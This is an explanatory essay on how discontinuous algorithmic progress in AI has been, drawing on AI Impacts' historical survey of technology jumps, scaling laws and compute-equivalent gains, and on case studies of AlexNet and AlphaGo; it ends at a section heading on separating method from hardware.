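# How discontinuous past algorithmic advances in AI have been

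## What is a discontinuity, and how is one measured?

A discontinuity in technological progress is a result far above the level expected for its date from the earlier trend. Researchers have long disagreed about whether artificial intelligence advances through such jumps. Some hold that single insights have suddenly expanded what AI systems can do, and they cite famous systems such as the image classifier AlexNet (2012) and the Go program AlphaGo (2016). Others hold that performance has risen gradually as researchers refined known methods and used more computing power, and that the famous systems look abrupt mainly to people who had not followed earlier results.

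The disagreement affects what to expect next. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by a group that studies the future of AI, advanced AI that arrives through a large discontinuity is arguably more likely to come sooner than people predict, to shift power and to be dangerous. But "sudden" and "gradual" are imprecise, and the same event can be described as either depending on how progress is measured.

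### Compute, benchmarks and scaling laws

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developer trains it by running it on examples and changing the numbers so that it makes fewer mistakes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the amount they use is growing about fivefold a year.

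Researchers usually measure a trained model's abilities with a benchmark, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. The score is often the percentage of right answers. Loss is a finer measure of error. For a language model, it falls as the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a common form:

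L ≈ α·C⁻ᵝ + γ

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and α and β are constants that researchers fit to observed models. γ is the irreducible loss, which would remain at any amount of compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. A second, S-shaped curve then converts loss into a benchmark score.

The exponent β tends to be small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured about 0.093 for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. At that value, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss. This relationship between compute and loss has held across six orders of magnitude in model size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also warns that it is an observed pattern and could fail beyond the tested range. The pattern is very useful for studying jumps because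 it lets researchers estimate what more compute alone would have achieved.

### What a better method is worth

Performance also rises because methods improve, but benchmark points measure that improvement poorly. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compare a rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% with one from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes less than half of the errors and the second removes nearly all of them. They therefore held performance fixed and asked how much less compute later methods needed to reach it. Algorithmic progress, in this sense, is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) likewise counts a method as twice as good if it gets the same result with half the compute. Many estimates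 also count the benefit of better training data, which is why the research group Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

The compute-equivalent gain applies the same idea to a single innovation. If the old method reaches some score with compute C and the new method reaches it with C/f, the gain is f. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate the gain by starting with equal compute rather than equal scores. It compares two models given the same compute, one trained the old way and one with the improvement. It then estimates how much compute the old way would have needed to match the improved model, and divides that by the compute actually used. If the old way would have needed 500 units and the improved model used 100, the gain is 5.

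A gain of 5 is measured against a particular older method, on a particular test, at a particular scale. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function, f(C), because an innovation can help little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. The choice of test can matter even more. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the extra training behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute at following instructions, but nothing on many other language benchmarks.

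Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to match the new one's performance. It equals actual compute times f, the new method's gain. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold, while better methods made each operation about 25 times more productive. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. The same accounting applies to any single new model. If it had ten times its predecessor's compute and a method with a gain of 3, its effective compute was thirty times higher, but only the factor of 3 can support a claim about insight.

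### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the past trend a result was. A researcher picks a metric, collects the best known value at each date, and works out the average yearly rate of progress up to the previous record. The researcher then extends that rate to the date of the new result to get a predicted value, and divides the gap between the actual and predicted values by the yearly rate. In the example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, so the predicted value today is 610. The actual value is 800, which is 190 higher, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

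AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departs from it, because missing a trend line drawn through sparse, noisy data is unsurprising.

The measured size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. Suppose a metric reads 100, 200 and 400 in three successive years, then 3,200 in the fourth. If the trend is linear, the metric had been gaining an average of 150 a year and would have reached 550. The new result is 2,650 above that, or about 18 years of progress at once. But the first three readings also fit yearly doubling, which predicts 800, and 3,200 is two doublings above that, so the jump is worth 2 years. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves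 in ambiguous cases, so under its rules the answer here would be 2 years. Estimates for real cases can differ as much. The SS *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size and 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Thresholds of ten and a hundred years suit ships and bridges, where records rose slowly over generations, but they are almost out of reach in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a rate of algorithmic progress of about threefold a year, with anything from twofold to sixfold compatible with the data. At threefold, a new method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 equals about 2 years of algorithmic progress (between 1.3 and 3.3 years across the whole range). The same method equals only ten months of growth in effective compute, which grows about fifteenfold a year because training compute also grows fivefold.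 A ten-year discontinuity in algorithmic efficiency would require a single method with a gain of about 59,000, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the gain from all innovations together between 2012 and 2023 at roughly 22,000. A hundred-year discontinuity would require a gain of about 10⁴⁷, which exceeds the number of operations in the largest training runs by some twenty orders of magnitude.

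Benchmarks also saturate, which limits the size of the discontinuities they can show. Hernandez and Brown note that AI systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, but 9 months on GLUE, a later test of language understanding. No result on a test that saturates so quickly could be ten years early, so "no ten-year discontinuity" is a weak finding in AI. A jump of one or two years is already significant in this field, and a fair assessment has to look for jumps of that size.

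### A step, a steeper line and a shock to society

A level jump is a one-time step above the trend line, after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, with or without a step. Nobody can tell the two apart when the first surprising result appears. The table continues the doubling metric from above, this time with a milder surprise of 1,600 in the fourth year.

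| | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend (doubling) | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Level jump, then doubling again | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Slope change to quadrupling | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 |

After the level jump, the metric stays one year ahead of the old trend, whereas after the slope change its lead grows from one year to two, then three. A slope change that looks modest at first can therefore matter far more than a large jump. Some events include both. In 1987, a new material abruptly raised the record temperature for superconductors, and the record then climbed by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. In such cases, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point and starts a new, faster trend only at the third point.

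With enough data, a statistical test can identify a discontinuity. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts in their taste for research experiments, first fitted a single exponential trend to its results. The points lay below the trend in the middle of the period and above it at both ends, as they would if growth had been slow and then quick. It then tested a break at every model release date that left at least three models on each side, fitting separate trends before and after. The break that most improved the fit over a single trend was in December 2025. *TasteVal* also let the break date vary when calculating the uncertainty of the new slope, which is sensible because a search over many dates will always find a best-fitting break, even if the underlying trend never changed.

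The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes discontinuous advances from those that are fast but continuous. A metric that has doubled every month for years is advancing fast but continuously.

A sudden technical advance can affect society gradually. Hospitals often need another three to five years to put a diagnostic system into wide use after it has matched human accuracy in research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while most software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Steady technical progress can also have sudden effects, when a system becomes cheaper or more reliable than the alternative and its users switch within months.

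### Capability has no natural unit

Measuring a discontinuity assumes a metric on which equal distances mean equal amounts of progress. Ship length is such a metric but general capability is not, which is a serious objection to any talk of jumps in "what AI can do". A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better, because nobody knows whether the step from 40% to 50% is as large as the step from 80% to 90%. Stretching the upper end of the scale can create a jump in a smooth series, and compressing it can remove one, without changing the ranking of the models.

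Merging many benchmarks into one score eases the problem of short-lived tests, but the shape of progress still depends on the choice of scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the zero and the unit by convention, and they acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do. The spacing between models also depends on the assumption that an S-shaped curve links capability to score on every benchmark. Their scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The same series of models can therefore show linear progress on the combined scale and exponential progress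 in time horizon.

The compute-equivalent gain avoids part of the objection because it requires only a judgement that two models perform equally well on a test, and stretching the scale cannot change that. But it is hard to measure when a system does something for the first time, which is where any discontinuity would appear. No older method has reached that level, so a researcher can only extrapolate how much compute the older method would have needed. Hernandez and Brown left such gains out of their main estimate for this reason, and suspected that they were larger than the ones they could observe.

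### Four questions for any claimed jump

A claim that AI "leapt" is indefinite until someone specifies the metric. The same advance can produce a huge improvement on one test and none on another, as InstructGPT did.

A claim of discontinuity should specify the earlier trend it is measured against, including the shape of the curve, the dates it covers and the number of data points behind it. There is little reason to trust a line based on only two earlier results, because a line can be drawn through any two points.

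When progress seems to speed up, the cause may be extra compute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal on when AI companies should tighten their safety measures, therefore recommends checking for a break in the use of training or experimental compute in such cases. The compute that a model uses while answering should be counted too, since a model that works longer on each question may score higher with no change in its training.

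Progress can look discontinuous when records of earlier technology are missing. AI Impacts found two improvements in cotton ginning, from 1747 and 1788, that each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but it suspects this is because so little is now known about earlier machines.

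## How often have other technologies jumped?

AI Impacts looked for jumps in other technologies to learn how common they are before considering what is special about AI. Its researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty through their website, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They collected about ninety suggestions. They set many aside for lack of historical data, and at the end of 2019 they still had about fifty to examine or finish. The completed work covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to syphilis deaths.

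Katja Grace (2020), reporting for the group, counts 63 events that put some metric at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend. In 48 of them, the earlier data were too sparse or noisy for the departure to be remarkable. The other 15 were robust, and five of these equalled between ten and a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), a set of pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). The remaining ten each equalled more than a century of progress.

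| Event | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
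| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

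Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, these discontinuities accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

### What caused the largest jumps

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump caused by a new physical principle. An explosive's strength is usually measured by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. That number had risen from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years. For Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, it was about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate on an exponential trend, and at more than 3,000 years on a linear trend or one that leaves out gunpowder. The choice of curve matters far less here than for the *Great Eastern*, because the jump is thousands of years on each of these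 trends.

Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that almost nothing lies between the two ranges. A large physical advantage doesn't always appear in the first working version. For example, the first jet-propelled cars to beat piston-engined ones were only slightly faster. Grace argues that nobody could have built a weak nuclear bomb first because a bomb needs a critical mass, enough material for the chain reaction to sustain itself. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons exist, including an American one with the force of only ten tons of TNT. The reply was that the claim concerns energy per unit of weight, and on that measure the small weapon is much closer to other nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, but Grace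 tentatively concludes that the money made the bomb arrive sooner, not that it made the bomb more powerful.

High-temperature superconductors also came from basic science, but the surprising idea came a year before the large jump. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below some temperature. The record for that temperature was 4.2 kelvin in 1911 and reached 35 kelvin in 1986 with an unexpected type of material, a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Physicists had thought that theory ruled out anything above about 30 kelvin. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts it as only 26 years of progress, and Grace does not consider that jump robust. In 1987 a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin. The gain of 58 kelvin equaled 140 years of progress at the 1911 to 1986 average of 0.41 kelvin a year. An exponential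 curve through the same two endpoints would give about 34 years, which is still a jump but not a large one by AI Impacts' definition.

The faster progress that followed lasted only until most of the easy gains from the new family of materials were gone. The record rose from 93 kelvin in 1987 to just over 130 in 1993, or about 6 kelvin a year. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the record at ordinary pressure then stood for more than 30 years, until researchers reached 151 kelvin.

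The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic produced a jump for a different reason. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record reflected sixteen years of improvement at once. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have kept up its top speed across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

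The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. To cross the Atlantic at all, a missile had to travel at about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier aircraft in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* flew at 288 knots. Grace notes that anyone watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have predicted this jump.

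The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, though it needed no new principle and crossed no threshold. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, apparently made it that large because he thought it was a good idea. The owners never filled its holds, it ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 42 kilometres into the air, but the shells were small, the gun could hit only a target the size of a city, and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building. Both jumps were large because people had previously had little interest in building bigger ships or firing shells higher.

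### Where jumps tend to occur

The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun produced jumps in product features, the type of metric that jumped most often. AI Impacts uses this term for desirable qualities of a usable object that are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. Metrics close to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a person can clean in a day, jumped even less. AI Impacts examined six of these and found two discontinuities, neither of them large. The numbers are small, and product features may be easier to measure, but the pattern fits the idea that people who care about an outcome search hard for improvements and take the small ones as they become available.

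AI benchmarks vary in this respect. Companies compete directly on how well their models write software, so that ability resembles the purpose of a product. An ability that nobody has been trying to improve is more like a product feature, and a sudden rise in it would be less surprising and weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

Discontinuities also tended to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a surprising result is a reason to expect further fast progress, and returning to the old forecast would be a mistake.

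The data show no clear break at the invention of penicillin, the cotton gin or the printing press, though many people would call all three breakthroughs and their effects on society were real. Penicillin brought no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend, and American cotton production was growing just as fast before it. The printing press seems mainly to have made book production grow faster. AI Impacts estimates that the time Western Europe took to double its output of books fell from 104 years to 43.

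### Problems with the 32% figure

AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound. People had suggested these technologies because they looked abrupt, and AI Impacts acknowledges that its sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. The rate therefore does not show that AI has about a one-in-three chance of a large jump. There is also some bias in the other direction, since the researchers followed some trends for only a limited period and could have missed jumps outside it.

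The choice of metric is a deeper problem, because the researchers generally chose it after hearing about the invention. The first transatlantic telegraph needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner. The telegraph's jump of 2,085 years therefore exists only for short messages. Nuclear weapons, the largest jump of all when measured by weight, show no clear advance in cost. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 with the development programme included, in 2014 dollars. TNT cost around $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough and favours TNT, because the TNT figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb.

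Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, offers the cost figures as some support for the view that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most. The same essay also gives a good reason to doubt this. One aeroplane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while the equivalent in conventional bombs needed a great many aeroplanes and crews, which cost far more than the explosives. The jump might well reappear in the total cost of destroying a city. One can nearly always find a smooth metric for a technology after the event, so finding one does not show that the change was gradual in the respect that mattered.

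The assumed shape of the trend matters even more for the Royal Navy's battleships than for the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* finds seventeen discontinuities in their tonnage and displacement assuming linear or exponential growth, and none assuming hyperbolic growth, which gets ever steeper as it approaches a fixed date.

### A count that did not start from jumps

Nuño Sempere tried to remove the selection bias by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's material on the history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous, answering yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, printing, radar, transistors and aluminium production. He then assumed that about a third of the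 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to jump. Leaving out printing, the big discontinuities came an average of 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. He therefore put the chance of a jump at about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. For AI, he raised this to 2% a year and raised the chance of ever having a large robust discontinuity to 30%. Together, these imply about a 0.6% chance a year. He admitted that he had no principled method for these adjustments, which he made partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might already have been a discontinuity.

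Commenters disputed that example. One argued that GPT-3 had followed a known scaling law, so any jump would have been in spending rather than technology. Sempere himself then looked at the model's error on text and found no sign of a jump.

A member of the AI Impacts team objected that the list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is more likely to have a jump somewhere. The two projects had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three of them. That is consistent with Sempere's guess of a third, though eight cases are weak evidence. A larger weakness is that his count relies on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles, without a common measure of the jumps' size.

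Another commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archival work and hindsight, almost any development looks continuous on some graph, even the Industrial Revolution. The commenter thought it would be more useful to ask whether the effects came too suddenly for other groups to respond, as large Western ships did for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not explained jumps away this way, and that he counted radar as discontinuous even though engineers improved it through several wartime versions. The objection still matters when considering consequences, because steady progress can surprise a government that is not following a technology. But that surprise comes from the government's inattention and does not show whether a single insight caused the advance.

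### Is human-level AI a special case?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that large discontinuities have been rare in technology generally, so without further information, a jump is unlikely around the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The group considers eleven reasons for treating AI as an exception and finds none convincing, though it regards the question as open.

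The first step has weakened since the group wrote it. The page mentions about five verified discontinuities, and after the full count Grace considered them more common than she had before, though "still not that common". Large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of progress, which approximates the chance that a given level of performance, such as human-level AI, falls inside one. That figure is probably too high because of how people nominated the cases, but it is not negligible. The rate over time is less relevant. Trends in the collection averaged one large robust discontinuity per thousand years, which suggests about a 1% chance per decade, but many of those trends include centuries in which little happened.

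Several of the eleven reasons draw on human evolution. Humans are far more successful than other apes after a short period of separate evolution, so perhaps a small improvement in a mind can bring a very large gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering. Developers aiming directly at those abilities might have produced a series of intermediate minds, each somewhat better than the last. Much of the human advantage may also come from language and shared knowledge rather than individual intelligence.

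A more direct argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, and whoever discovered it would gain most of its value at once. The reply is that people have invented many simple things and discontinuities have remained rare. This reply is reasonable, but the historical project never tested it. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps come more from insights than from "turning known cranks of progress". Nuclear fission and the copper-oxide ceramics suggest that a basic discovery can produce a very large jump, but the eight trends most closely related to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

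Feedback could produce very fast change without a jump. If AI improves AI research, each advance could arrive a little sooner than the last, and the result might look like a jump. AI Impacts answers that positive feedback loops are common but rarely grow fast enough to dominate events, so the argument needs specific evidence that this one would. It gives less weight to the fact that developers can copy a finished AI system cheaply, because the same is true of all software and each copy normally replaces a program that was only slightly worse. Copying can enlarge a jump that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it would create one.

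Of AI Impacts' replies, the one about thresholds looks weakest against the later evidence. Steadily improving AI may suddenly become able to do a whole job, just as a steadily improving boat may suddenly become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds that developers will spend more to cross a valuable threshold, until the extra cost uses up much of the gain. That argument concerns value for money and does not rule out a jump in what the technology can do, such as the flight of 1919 or the missile of 1957.

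The related argument from uneven skills is that a machine needs every skill a job requires before it can replace the person doing it, and by then it may be far better than people at some of those skills. Aeroplanes, for example, were already much faster than ships when they first had the range to cross the ocean. AI Impacts replies that one kind of system often replaces another, yet discontinuities are rare. But four of the ten largest discontinuities in its own collection came from such replacements: the two telegraph cables and the aeroplane overtook ships, and the missile overtook aeroplanes. AI Impacts also replies, more convincingly, that people can use a machine for the parts of a job it already does well, as drivers do with satellite navigation, so much of the improvement arrives before the machine can do the job alone. Early aeroplanes could not be used this way on the Atlantic crossing,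 because a passenger in 1910 could not fly half the distance and travel the rest by ship.

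## Did AlexNet and AlphaGo break the trends before them?

The image classifier AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo can each be compared with a prior trend, because earlier programs were scored on the same measures. The trend before AlexNet consists of only two contests, while the one before AlphaGo covers about three decades.

### AlexNet's margin in the ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs, sorted into roughly 22,000 categories by workers hired online. From 2010 to 2017, researchers held a yearly contest on part of it. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, then ran them on images without labels. A program could name five categories for each image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014)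 gives the winning errors up to 2014, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the 2015 figure.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Share of the previous winner's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

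Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in 2012. The best of the five other entries that year had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on the scale used for error. A straight line through the first two contests falls by 2.4 percentage points a year and predicts an error of 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error was 7 points lower, which put it about three years ahead. The lead is four years if the trend is linear in the logarithm of the error, and six if it is linear in the reciprocal. AI Impacts considers these two scales more plausible because a point of error is harder to remove when few are left. All three figures fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but they are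 large for a field that moves as fast as AI.

The figures are also fragile because the earlier rate of progress comes from a single interval between two contests, the second of which had only four entrants. If the 2011 winner had done one percentage point better, the linear estimate would have halved to 1.5 years.

The results after 2012 are better evidence of a break than the 2012 jump itself. The winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet had. If AlexNet had been only a one-time jump, progress would have returned to its old pace, with each winner removing around a tenth. Some of the later progress came from extra effort, since 24 teams entered in 2013 and 36 in 2014, compared with 21 in the first three contests combined. But nearly all of the new entrants used AlexNet's approach, so the change is more naturally described as a lasting increase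 in the rate of progress, even though the earlier rate is very uncertain.

### What was new in AlexNet

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image so that it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Researchers had trained such networks since the 1980s with backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. But networks with many layers had been disappointing. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained one with eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. In a prologue to a later reprint, they attributed the earlier failures to too little labelled data and far too little computation. ImageNet supplied the data. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips developed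 for video games that do many simple calculations at once.

AlexNet did contain newer ideas, and its designers measured how much some of them reduced the top-5 error. Splitting a larger network across two GPUs lowered it by 1.2 percentage points, normalising the signals between layers by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring signals by 0.3. Together these account for less than 3 of the 9.4 points by which AlexNet beat the 2011 winner. Two other ideas probably mattered more, but neither has a comparable error figure. A simpler response function for the artificial neurons made a small test network learn six times faster, and the designers wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, kept the network from fitting its training images too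 closely.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, gave a similar account in a 2013 email quoted in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). He wrote that AlexNet's result had stunned the whole field, but described the method as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop" and a few tricks. He credited the success to very efficient GPU code, which let the team train a model in about a week and spend eight months trying variations.

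The jump also partly reflects who entered the contest. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody submitted a deep-learning system in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. The earlier trend therefore describes a different family of methods, in which people hand-designed the image features that a program would look for. Convolutional networks had been improving outside ImageNet. Krizhevsky and his colleagues noted that their design resembled one by Dan Cireşan and others, which also ran on GPUs and won four image-recognition contests between May 2011 and September 2012. All of this earlier work showed up in the ImageNet record at once, much as sixteen years of aeroplane development showed up in the record for crossing the Atlantic in 1919.

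The contest ranked entries by error alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the method and how much from compute. Method and compute were also closely connected. Krizhevsky and his colleagues argued that hand-designed systems gain less from extra data and computation than systems that learn, so running the older programs for longer might not have closed the gap. They also expected their own results to improve with faster GPUs and larger datasets alone.

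### Go programs before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Amateurs advance through the kyu ranks and then the dan ranks. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, about one for each rank of difference, so players often measure gaps in strength in stones.

The Elo system rates players from their wins and losses. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the expected share of games that the stronger player wins is

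P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games, 230 points means 79%, and 400 points means 91%. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. As *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) points out, a steady gain in Elo is therefore already exponential growth in those odds, and a straight line is a reasonable way to extend the trend.

Go programs were weak for decades. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*, beginners could beat the best programs of the 1980s, and professionals could beat later programs even after giving them ten or more extra stones. Around 2006, programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays many quick games from the current position to the end, notes which first moves lead to the most wins, and plays more games from those moves. By the late 2000s, such programs had reached the lower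 dan ranks.

Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Over shorter periods progress was uneven. In a challenge against strong young players during the 1990s, the handicap a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years. Between 2009 and 2013 a version of Zen, one of the best programs, gained close to one dan a year. Grace attributed about half of the long-run progress to hardware. Doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points, and each further doubling added less.

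Chess gives some idea of how large a step can occur within a generally smooth record. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She also found that nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 seemed to come in one step around 2008, when a new version of Rybka took the lead. The gain was roughly 200 to 250 points, or four to five years of progress at the usual rate. One of the rating lists showing the step changed its hardware at the same time, so the exact size of the step is uncertain.

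Researchers had applied neural networks to Go before AlphaGo. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a convolutional network that predicted an expert human player's next move correctly 44.4% of the time. Another group built a similar network which, without looking ahead, won 11% of its games against Pachi, an established tree-search program. All four members of that group later co-authored the AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016).

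### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can examine every continuation. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to select which moves to consider and another to estimate who was winning without playing every game to its end.

DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network on nearly 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. The network assigns a probability to each move that a human expert might make, and its most likely move matched the human's 57% of the time. DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also beat Pachi 85% of the time, compared with 11% for the earlier network. If Pachi was equally strong in both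 tests, that is a gain of about 660 Elo points in roughly a year.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Researchers had thought this kind of evaluation was intractable in Go. DeepMind first trained the network on complete human games, which failed because successive positions in a game are almost identical and the network memorised the results. DeepMind solved this by training it on one position from each of more than 30 million games that the improved policy network played against itself.

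During a match, AlphaGo combines both networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, each simulation moves down the tree of possible continuations, always choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, but keeps trying them only if the results are good. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages two evaluations of it, the value network's estimate v and the result z of a rollout, which is a very fast simulated game played to the end. It then uses this average to update Q for every move along the path. After thousands of simulations, AlphaGo plays the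 move that the search tried most often.

### Separating the method from the hardware

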